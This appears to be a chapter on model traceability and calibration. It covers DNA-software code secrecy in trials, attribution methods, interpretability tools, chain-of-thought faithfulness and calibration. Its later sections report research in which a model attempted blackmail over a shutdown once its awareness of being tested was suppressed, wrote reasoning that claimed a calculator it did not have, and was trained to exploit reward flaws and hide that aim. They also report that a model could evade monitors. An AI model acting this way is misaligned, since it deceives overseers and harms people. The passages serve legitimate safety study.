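The telescope team could read its own software, but defendants in criminal trials often can't read the programs that prosecutors use against them, even when the statistical method is public. Secrecy is one of Burrell's three sources of opacity, and it doesn't depend on how complicated a model is.

Probabilistic genotyping programs analyse DNA from several people mixed together, as on a gun that four people have handled. In such a mixture the genetic variants overlap, some fail to show up, and stray ones appear from contamination. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, the same kind of number that the ship's officers used:

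$$\frac{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{the suspect contributed})}{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{an unrelated person contributed instead})}$$

In 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City and killed one person. Police arrested Corey Pickett and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. Traditional analysis identified him as the main source of DNA in two samples from the mask, but the samples from the guns were too poor to analyze this way. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele linked Pickett to both the revolver and the mask.

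Cybergenetics had published its method but kept the source code as a trade secret. Pickett's lawyers asked to see the code. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder and the prosecution's expert, replied that the code had about 170,000 lines and that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. The company offered a supervised inspection, with an automatic fine of $1,000,000 for breaking its terms. The defence expert could have taken only handwritten notes and could not have run the code.

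In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ruled for Pickett. It held that defendants can have TrueAllele's code, under a confidentiality order, if they show a particular need for it. The judges distinguished between whether a method is valid and whether a program carries it out correctly. In 2016 the US president's science advisers had called for independent checks of both, but nobody outside the company that makes TrueAllele had checked its code. Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice, added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than any in the company's validation studies.

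The court relied heavily on faults in two similar programs. New York City had used one, FST, in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge released its code, the defence expert Nathaniel Adams found coding errors and discovered that the program did not follow the method in its validation studies. The other was STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. The court said analysts had found coding errors in it in 2015, after its developers had to reveal the code.

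People still dispute how those faults came to light. The developers of STRmix (2021) replied that some statements about their program in the Pickett briefs were incorrect. Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider and, according to Cybergenetics, argued that testing, rather than reading the code, had exposed the problems in both programs. In a later case, lawyers for the State of New Jersey accused a defence expert of misrepresenting the STRmix faults. The prosecutors' argument in Pickett implies that both programs had problems, so a published method was not enough to prevent them.

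### What courts have decided since

A few weeks after the Pickett ruling, a federal judge in Pennsylvania also ordered prosecutors to hand over TrueAllele's code, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). Recent appeals have favored the prosecution. In December 2025, Oklahoma's top criminal court upheld a conviction that relied partly on the program BulletProof. The court rejected the argument that nobody could assess the program's reliability without its source code, according to NonDoc's *Court of Criminal Appeals allows use of 'BulletProof,' probabilistic genotyping software program* (2026).

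In March 2026 a federal appeals court approved TrueAllele in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, in an opinion by Judge Emil Bove. Police had found a gun in Anderson's home with DNA from four people on it, and TrueAllele gave a ratio of 11.5 trillion. Perlin, who invented the program and has an interest in it, describes the case in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*. The court said the defence could have tested TrueAllele on mixtures of known origin but had not, and it refused to allow what it called "a fishing expedition" through the code. Perlin adds that defence experts had already spent a week inspecting the code in another case.

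Anderson's lawyers cited a typical rate of six errors per thousand lines of code, which would mean about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele. The court called this kind of argument speculation. An average from other software can't show that any error changed Anderson's result, but it is a good reason to expect some errors in TrueAllele.

Perlin also ran five other programs on the same DNA data, and their ratios ranged from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion. All five connected Anderson to the gun, as Perlin emphasises, but the highest ratio is about ten billion times the lowest. If Anderson had been one of a million equally likely people, a ratio of 1,710 would make the probability that he contributed about 0.2%, while a ratio of 17.2 trillion would make the odds about 17 million to one that he did. The real prior odds were much higher, because the gun was in his home.

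Much of this gap arises because the simpler programs mainly use which genetic variants appear in the sample, while the more powerful ones also use the strength of each signal. An expert can learn this from the published methods without seeing any secret code. A juror who hears only "11.5 trillion" would not know how much the choice of program mattered.

Perlin's company also reported that only one in 146 trillion people would match as strongly as Anderson did. Nobody could confirm that figure by testing people, since far fewer have ever lived. It must come from a calculation, so it depends on the assumptions used.

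Access to the genotyping code would not expose every fault either. According to Forensic Magazine's *Security Flaw Left Popular DNA Software Vulnerable to Hacking for 30 Years*, researchers discovered in May 2026 that someone could almost undetectably alter the output of another program, which most American crime laboratories use to read DNA evidence. Any such change would happen before the data reached TrueAllele, so an expert who read all 170,000 lines of its code would not find it.

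### What makes a model traceable in practice

A Bayesian model is traceable only if the people who build and run it make it so, and some of that work is expensive. They can keep the number of parts small, or at least divide a large model into pieces that someone can test separately. They can check what each part means, for example by comparing the ship's "drone" labels with the crew's later identifications of the same contacts. They can also release the code in a form that outsiders can run. Letting an expert read the code under supervision, with pen and paper, is a poor substitute because the expert can't change an input and see what happens.

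Using this access also takes expertise, which may have to come from more than one person. Adams told the New Jersey court that he would need to consult specialists in biology, statistics and software to evaluate TrueAllele properly. A defendant who can't pay for them gains little from an order to disclose the code. The watch officer similarly has to depend on engineers who have examined the tracking filter.

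A company can release a deep network's code and weights and hire experts to study them, just as it can with a Bayesian model. Finding out what the network's millions of parts mean is harder.

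## The case that deep networks can be made traceable

Some researchers accept that deep networks are opaque now but think better tools can make them traceable. The simplest tools estimate how much each input affected the output, without examining the network's internals. Other tools help researchers interpret the numbers computed between input and output, such as the 0.58 from unit 311 that meant nothing to the watch officer. Many language models also write out their reasoning in words anyone can read.

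### Dividing an output among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for one output. A popular method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game.

Suppose a bank's network gives a typical applicant a 5% probability of default. One applicant has missed two payments and has just started a new job, and the network gives her 45%. To divide the difference between these two facts, an analyst runs the network four times, replacing her details with typical ones where necessary:

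| Details of hers that the network receives | Probability of default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Missed payments only | 0.20 |
| New job only | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.45 |

The missed payments add 0.15 if the analyst enters them first and 0.35 if she enters them after the new job. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

$$\phi_{\text{payments}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.20-0.05) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.45-0.10) = 0.25$$

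$$\phi_{\text{job}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10-0.05) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.45-0.20) = 0.15$$

The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between her score and the typical one. Averaging removes the effect of input order, which did affect the probabilities in the drone table. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations to try, so software usually tests a sample.

Shapley values show which inputs moved this output away from the typical one, and by how much. They don't show how the inputs worked together. Half of the 0.40 appears only when both facts are present, and the method splits that half equally between them. A different network might estimate 0.30 from the missed payments alone and 0.20 from the new job alone. Its Shapley values would be the same, but if the missed payments turned out to be a clerical error, the first network's estimate would fall to 0.10 and the second's to 0.20. The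 values also don't show whether 0.45 was a good estimate.

Correlated inputs cause a further problem for Shapley values. Suppose a network answers yes whenever input B is positive and ignores input A, but A and B are always equal in the data. The output is 1 for someone with positive values, compared with an average of 0.5. If the analyst fills in a missing input from a random person's record, B gets all 0.5 of the credit. If she fills it in from people who match on the other input, A reveals B, and each gets 0.25. The first method identifies the input the network uses, but only by testing combinations that never occur, while the second gives half the credit to an input the network ignores. An operator who sees a chart of Shapley values needs to know which method produced it.

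### An explanation that hid race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, use a similar pair of inputs to prove a stronger version of Rudin's point about COMPAS, that an explanation can agree with the model in every case and still name the wrong input. Their model answers yes when input B is at least zero, and their explanation applies the same rule to input A. Because A always equals B, the two rules always give the same answer. If B were race and A a perfect stand-in for it, the explanation would hide the model's use of race.

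They then tested whether such explanations mislead people, recruiting 47 law students who all reported at least some familiarity with bail decisions. The students marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use and which it should leave out. The facts came from American court records of about 32,000 people released on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and thought previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court were the most relevant.

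Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that instead used race and gender, ignored the two relevant facts, and was 83% accurate. Their software then produced three explanations of the model as if-then rules, and each agreed with the model on 97% to 99% of test cases. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one explanation, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

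| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions the two relevant facts | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so one person's answer could move a percentage by ten points, but that can't account for a gap this wide. The students also knew from the instructions that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes. Most of the reasons they gave for their answers concerned race and gender.

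Lakkaraju and Bastani designed these explanations to mislead, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary explanations mislead. But it shows that a company with something to hide could produce a misleading one with fairly standard software. The students answered a question about trust but never used the model to decide a case, so the experiment measured their attitudes toward the model rather than their reliance on it.

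The other six students could explore the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to prove much, but an explanation seems harder to abuse when its readers can choose the questions. Anyone with access to a model can also test it more directly by changing only a defendant's recorded race and checking whether the output changes. This would catch a model that uses race itself, but not one that uses postcode as a substitute.

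### Features and attribution graphs

Researchers can run similar experiments on the numbers inside a network, but first they have to find something worth changing. Single units are a poor choice because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a way around this. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model. The method has five steps:

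1. Train a replacement for part of the network. It imitates the original using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time.
2. Label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. One might respond to mentions of Texas, for example.
3. For a single prompt, calculate how much each active feature affected the others and the answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of features joined by arrows.
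4. Remove the parts of the graph that mattered little, and group features with similar meanings.
5. Change those features in the original network and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In one example, the model correctly completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised this answer or worked out the state first. In the graph, the word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both groups then activated features that promote the word "Austin". Dallas also connected directly to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

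The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they ran the original prompt again and replaced the Texas features with the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

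Replacing the feature labeled "Texas" with one for California made the model output "Sacramento", which partly answers Wentworth's point that labels play no part in the mathematics. A researcher could easily mislabel a feature, but someone relying on a wrong label probably would not have predicted this result.

A medical example is closer to the decisions that operators face. The researchers described to the model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain under the ribs and abnormal liver tests, and prompted it for one more symptom to ask about. Its output was visual disturbances. The graph showed active features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned. The pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed them, the output changed to loss of appetite, which fits a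 bile duct disorder, the other diagnosis in the graph. A doctor could compare these steps with her own reasoning, much as the ship's officers could read their table of log-odds.

But that was a textbook case. For another patient, who had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was weighing one heart condition against another.

### How far the graphs can be trusted

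Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model was doing. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so each graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given the network's attention patterns, which determine what information it carries from one word to another. And a graph of active features can't easily show why something didn't happen, such as why a model did not refuse a dangerous request.

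In some intervention experiments, the researchers had to push features far beyond their normal levels to change the network's answer, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Other researchers have criticised sparse autoencoders, a related and more common tool for finding features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that when they trained the tool on the same network from different random starting points, in one case only about 30% of the features were the same. Thomas Heap and colleagues found that features from an untrained network with random weights seemed about as easy to interpret as those from a trained one. A team at Google DeepMind found that a much simpler method detected harmful requests better than the features did, and made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

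These results seriously weaken the case for treating a list of readable features as an explanation. They do less to weaken a claim that researchers have tested by intervention, as with Texas and California, because changing a meaningless feature would be unlikely to change the answer in the predicted way.

### Reading the words a model is ready to use

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that is cheaper to run than an attribution graph. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for internal states that make a model more likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer *ℓ* they calculate

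$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers the network holds for one word of the text. The fraction measures how much a small change in *h* at layer *ℓ* would change *h* at the last layer, for that word or any later one. The average covers a thousand sample texts. The researchers multiply a layer's numbers by *J* and apply the model's usual final step, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. They then read the highest-scoring words, and they call this method the Jacobian lens.

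For example, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout of the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a test of 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in the smallest of three Claude models and 70% in the other two.

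The researchers also swapped the answers, to check whether the animal swap had worked only because the direction for "spider" already contained some trace of "8". Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, so the model seems to have identified the animal before working out the number of legs.

A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the result. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. "Spanish" was in the readout for both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on it. Someone who reads the words without intervening therefore can't tell which ones affected the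 result.

In one safety test, the model reads a fictional company's emails revealing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused on ethical grounds in most runs, but part of its good record depended on recognising the test, which a reliabilist would not have known from the scores alone.

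The lens lists single words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear as separate items. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts, and they warn that a well-practised bad habit might bypass these states entirely, as the fluent Spanish did. In an early independent check, Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, but the findings about traceability don't depend on that comparison.

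### Written reasoning as a trace

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Operators can read these steps without special tools, or have a second model scan them for signs of trouble. On hard problems the text also serves as working memory, so some of the computation has to pass through it. But nothing guarantees that the text describes the rest of the computation.

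Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's written reasoning with attribution graphs in three cases. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it followed the steps it wrote down. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In the third, the prompt added that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one. The same change in the square root problem didn't affect the model's final answer.

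In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. They added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old now, and models may mention other influences more often than they mention hints. But if written reasoning leaves out the decisive influence this often, an operator can't treat it as a complete account.

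A model's written reasoning can also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, in September 2026. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra's documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is roughly how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour from its written reasoning. At most output lengths, Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

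OpenAI adds in its safety overview that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes mainly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, so it reflects what Astra can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Its tests also suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model can behave better on average even as it becomes harder to check.

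Astra also uses a design called a looped transformer, which runs data through the same layers several times, allowing more computation before the model writes anything. Experts told Fortune (2026) that their main worry was that other companies would follow Astra's example and take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Gizmodo notes that Pachocki had already co-authored a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI.

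### What an operator can use in the moment

Feature attribution is the most practical of these tools for a watch officer with ten seconds to decide. If the image network classifies an object as a drone and the highlighted pixels are all in the sky around it, the officer has good reason to doubt the classification. If the pixels cover the object, the officer learns much less, since Rudin's maps for a husky and a flute looked almost the same. The network produces no written reasoning for the officer to check, and the Jacobian lens would be little help because it can only list words that a model can output, and this network can output only two.

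A loan officer has more time and can use attributions to look for errors in the data. If missed payments account for 0.25 of a score, the officer has reason to check that the applicant really missed them. The officer can't learn from the attribution whether missed payments should carry that much weight.

Written reasoning is most useful when the operator can check it independently. If a language model's advice to a doctor rests on a blood pressure of 162/98, she can check that reading against the patient's chart. If the whole argument is medically sound, she can act on it even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Mathematicians could likewise rely on their proof about knots without trusting the network that suggested it. When the doctor can't check the argument, she has to rely on the model's track record.

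Attribution graphs are not yet suitable for routine decisions. An operator would need training to use the interface, and the graph might not give a clear answer. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their medical example is not evidence that doctors can trust a model's answers without human experts.

### What an auditor can do with weeks

An auditor can use all of these methods and has time to test the findings. She can change one input across thousands of past cases, look for features or words that shouldn't matter, and suppress them to see which decisions change. If she finds that a network relies on an irrelevant cue, such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken, she knows what to test next.

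The Jacobian lens has shown some promise here. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" often appeared in the lens's readout, even on unrelated questions such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the hidden aim. But Gurnee and colleagues knew the aim and counted only those two words. An auditor who didn't know it would have to notice them among many harmless words.

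Finding a fault is stronger evidence than finding nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that her tools would find such a fault one time in four and never raise a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls only to

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.75}{0.20 \times 0.75 + 0.80 \times 1} \approx 0.16$$

These figures are invented, but Lindsey and colleagues also think their own method would very probably miss important computations. A clean result should therefore change an auditor's mind only slightly.

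Removing a fault is also harder than with the pneumonia model, where doctors could set asthma's contribution to zero. The model with the hidden aim recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient because its training had rewarded chocolate in recipes. Features connected with the hidden aim contributed to this answer, but several stronger pathways didn't involve them. Suppressing the features connected with the aim changed the answer to "vegetables", but an engineer would have to test many other recipes before concluding that the fault was gone.

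These methods require access to the network's internal numbers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that produces attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. An outside auditor can use these methods on a model with secret weights, such as Astra, only if the company gives her access or runs the experiments for her.

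## Whose stated confidence can be believed

An operator who can't examine a network's internal numbers can still check its stated confidence against the outcomes. Suppose the ship's network labels 100 contacts, each with 90% confidence, and the crew later finds that 75 of the labels were right. The network was overconfident, and the gap of 15 percentage points is its calibration error at that level of confidence.

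To get one figure for a whole model, analysts usually sort its predictions into groups of similar confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{expected calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. If the network also labels 300 contacts with 60% confidence and gets 189 of them (63%) right, the gap for that group is 3 points. The expected calibration error is then (100 × 15 + 300 × 3)/400, or 6 points.

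A small test gives only a rough measure of calibration. A perfectly calibrated network that assigns 90% confidence to each of 20 labels has about a 4% chance of getting 15 or fewer right. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. A credit model that is 90% confident about every applicant has a measured calibration error of zero if it is right about all the salaried applicants and 80% of an equal number of self-employed ones. A perfectly calibrated model can also be useless. If one contact in ten is a drone, a model that gives every contact a 10% probability of being a drone has no calibration error, but it can't distinguish drones from gulls.

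For a quantity such as distance, a model usually gives an interval. Statisticians call the share of intervals that contain the true value the *coverage*, and calibrated 95% intervals have a coverage of 95%.

### A Bayesian interval that misses a third of the time

A Bayesian interval has the right coverage only if the model's assumptions are right. Suppose an instrument takes *n* measurements of a fixed distance μ. The model assumes that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the true standard deviation is 2. The prior is flat, meaning it favours no distance over any other, so the interval depends only on the readings and the likelihood.

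Bayes' theorem then gives a normal posterior centred on the average reading, x̄, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The 95% interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n}}$$

But the average of *n* readings that each have a standard deviation of 2 really varies with a standard deviation of 2/√n. The interval contains μ whenever x̄ is within 1.96/√n of it. Dividing by the real standard deviation gives the probability of that:

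$$P\left(|\bar{x}-\mu| < \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n}}\right) = P\left(|Z| < \frac{1.96}{2}\right) = P(|Z| < 0.98) \approx 0.67$$

where *Z* is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number of readings has cancelled out. With 100 readings the interval extends 0.196 on either side of the average, and with 10,000 readings it extends 0.0196, but in both cases it misses the true distance about a third of the time. More data make the model more precise without making its confidence any more accurate.

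Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data*, give a similar case with a different bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution. The data are four times as spread out as the model assumes. In large samples, the model's nominal 95% intervals cover the true value about 56% of the time, and in 500 simulations with 50 readings each, they covered it 55% of the time.

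Both results follow from one formula. Let *A* be the average curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, which determines how wide the Bayesian interval is. Let *B* be the average squared slope that a single reading contributes there, which also affects how much the estimate really varies. In large samples,

$$\text{coverage of a nominal 95\% interval} \approx P\left(|Z| < 1.96\sqrt{A/B}\right)$$

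If the likelihood is right, *A* equals *B* and the coverage is 95%. In the distance example, *A* is 1 and *B* is 4, which gives the 0.98 above. With normal curves, an error as large as the one in the logistic example would have reduced coverage to 38%. The logistic model does better because it limits how much any extreme reading can shift the estimate.

A wrong prior usually does less lasting damage, because its influence fades as data accumulate, but it can still matter in small samples. In *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) simulated a regression with 100 observations, ten inputs and priors that did not match the process generating the true values. The Bayesian regions were often too narrow, especially when they had to cover all the parameters at once. With a matching prior, they were valid when the software sampled from the posterior directly. In a second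 study, of a model that psychologists use to explain correlated test scores, the regions were mostly valid even with mismatched priors, and some were wider than necessary.

### Repairing the intervals

The simplest remedy for the distance model is to compare the assumed standard deviation of 1 with the spread of the readings. A hundred readings with a standard deviation of 2 will almost always show a spread between about 1.7 and 2.3, so anyone who checks will see the error and can correct it. In larger models the error may be harder to find, or the statistician may have no better model to switch to. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews what can be done in those cases.

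One repair gives the likelihood less weight by raising it to a power *w* below 1. In the distance example, a *w* of ¼ widens the posterior's standard deviation from 1/√n to 2/√n, which restores 95% coverage. Choosing *w* is easy here because the true spread is known. In practice the statistician has to estimate that spread, and one value of *w* generally can't correct every parameter of a larger model. Other methods therefore reshape the posterior so that its width matches how much the estimate would vary from one dataset to another.

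A second group of repairs changes what the model learns from each reading. A heavy-tailed distribution gives extreme readings a higher probability, so a few outliers can't move the estimate far. A statistician can also replace the likelihood with a loss function, a formula that scores how badly each possible value fits the data. But a loss function has no natural scale. Doubling it leaves the best-fitting value unchanged and makes the posterior narrower, so someone has to calibrate the scale before the intervals mean anything. Jewson also describes sensitivity analysis, which the ship's officers did when they changed one assumption at a time.

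Wang and colleagues replace the full likelihood with a condition that the best-fitting value must satisfy, and let the data determine the width of the interval. This raised coverage in their logistic example from 55% to 92%. If the original model is right, their method can be less precise than ordinary Bayesian inference.

These methods correct an interval's width, which is enough when its centre is right. If the wrong assumption also shifts the estimate, the corrected interval will still shrink around the wrong value as data accumulate. In *The Well-Tempered Likelihood*, Nachman and Thaler (2026) propose dividing the evidence by a measure of how badly the best-fitting model matches the data, so that a poorly fitting model's interval can never shrink below a certain width. In their example, the model assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is 1.1, the data never count for more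 than about 1,900 readings, however many there are. If it is 1.5, the limit is about 24.

However, these intervals become too wide in large samples, and they would waste most of the data in the distance example, where the average was right. Liu and colleagues instead protect against wrong priors. Their software searches for the parameter values for which the interval would fail most often and adjusts the stated confidence to allow for them, but this still assumes that the likelihood is right.

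### Confidence far from the training data

Deep networks can also become overconfident when an input is far from their training data. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that a very common kind of network, which replaces negative totals with zero, assigns almost total confidence to its answers once the input is far enough away.

The proof depends on how these networks respond when an engineer multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers. At first some units switch on and others switch off. Eventually no more of them switch, and from then on every score changes at a constant rate. Unless the rates for the top answers happen to be equal, the gap between the scores grows without limit. The ship's network gave "drone" a score of 4 and "bird" a score of 0, which the softmax formula turned into 0.982. Roughly twice as far out the scores might be 8 and 0, and the confidence would be

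$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + e^0} \approx 0.9997$$

The picture looks no more like a drone than it did before. The proof describes an extreme case, since a real camera can't produce infinitely bright pixels, but Hein and colleagues also found high confidence on ordinary pictures from unrelated collections. Dividing every score by a constant doesn't solve the problem, because the gap between scores still grows.

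Some Bayesian models behave in the same way. Suppose a model assumes that the speeds of birds and drones are normally distributed, with means of 12 and 20 metres per second and a standard deviation of 5 for each. A contact flying at 20 metres per second gets a likelihood ratio of about 3.6 in favour of a drone. A missile flying at 100 gets a ratio of about 470 billion, because the logarithm of the ratio also rises linearly with speed. The model wrongly classifies the missile as a drone with near certainty because birds and drones are its only options, and a speed of 100, though extremely improbable for a drone, is far more improbable for a bird.

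An officer can catch this error using information from the Bayesian model. A speed of 100 is 16 standard deviations above the average drone's, so the model can output an extremely low probability for the reading under both explanations. An ordinary image classifier has no equivalent figure because it is trained only to tell drones from birds, not to estimate how likely a picture is. Engineers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar pictures, but they then need to test that too.

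### What measurements of networks have found

Chuan Guo and colleagues made calibration a standard concern in deep learning in 2017. They tested a 110-layer network on small photographs in 100 categories and found an expected calibration error of about 16.5 points. A five-layer design from the 1990s was much better calibrated, though less accurate. Training rewards a network for higher confidence in correct answers, and a large network can keep growing more confident on its training pictures long after it has stopped improving on new ones.

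Their remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides all the scores by one number before the softmax step. An engineer chooses that number by testing the network's confidence on pictures it was not trained on. The division cut the calibration error from 16.5 points to about 1.3 and doesn't affect accuracy.

In 2025 Achim Hekler, Lukas Kuhn and Florian Buettner tested several recent large image models and found that they tended to be underconfident on pictures like those in their training data, so it is no longer safe to assume that image networks are overconfident. Temperature scaling and similar corrections worked well on such pictures. As pictures differed more from the training data, the corrections became less reliable and sometimes made calibration worse.

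Later stages of training can undo a language model's good calibration. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model's expected calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions was 0.7 percentage points after the first stage, in which it learned to predict text. The error rose to 7.4 points after further training to make the model a more useful assistant.

Models are often much worse calibrated when they have to state their confidence in words. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions published in *Nature* in January 2026, requires a confidence figure with each answer. GPT-4o got about 3% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 89 points. GPT-5, released in August 2025, got about 25% right with an error of 50 points. The error measure gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The exam also includes only questions that leading models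 of the time had failed, which made GPT-4o and its contemporaries look worse than they would on ordinary questions. GPT-5 came later, so that selection explains less of its error. Newer models may be better calibrated.

Part of the cause may be how developers score their models. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that declines to answer. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. The older one was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% of the time and almost never declined to answer. The newer one was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% of the time and declined the rest. The older model is slightly better on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

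### Ensembles

The easiest way to make networks' stated confidence more cautious is to train several and average their answers. In 2017 Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed training perhaps five copies that start from different random weights. Suppose five such networks are given a familiar picture of a drone, and their probabilities that it shows a drone are 0.97, 0.98, 0.96, 0.99 and 0.95, which average 0.97. For an odd shape in fog they might give 0.99, 0.90, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.96. The average is then 0.64, and the officer can see from the spread that the networks disagree.

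An ensemble comes with a modest mathematical guarantee. If a network's penalty on each case is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, the averaged probabilities never do worse than the members do on average:

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_m$$

Here *M* is the number of networks and $p_m$ is the probability that network *m* gave to the right answer. The ensemble may still be miscalibrated. Its confidence falls when it should only if the networks disagree on the cases they get wrong, and networks trained on the same photographs may make the same mistakes.

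### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network applies Bayes' theorem to a network's weights. The statistician specifies a prior for the weights, often a normal distribution centred on zero for each one, and a likelihood for the labels given the weights. Software then approximates the posterior, which covers all the versions of the network that are plausible given the data. To classify a new picture, the software draws many versions from the posterior, runs the picture through each and averages the predictions.

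As with any Bayesian model, the stated probabilities will be right on average over the cases the prior describes if the prior and likelihood match the process that produced the data and the software computes the posterior correctly. Each of these conditions is hard to meet for a large network.

Even with the same model and data, the method used to approximate the posterior can change a Bayesian network's predictions and stated confidence. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained networks on 500 noisy points from a simple curve and compared two methods. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo explores possible weights step by step and would reach the true posterior if it ran long enough. Variational inference finds the best match among simpler distributions that treat the weights as independent. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave more accurate predictions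 for wide networks, but its intervals were too narrow. Variational inference was usually less overconfident and much faster, but with one common type of unit, the predictions of wide networks reverted to the prior despite the data. An operator who knows only that a network is "Bayesian" can't tell which of these behaviours to expect.

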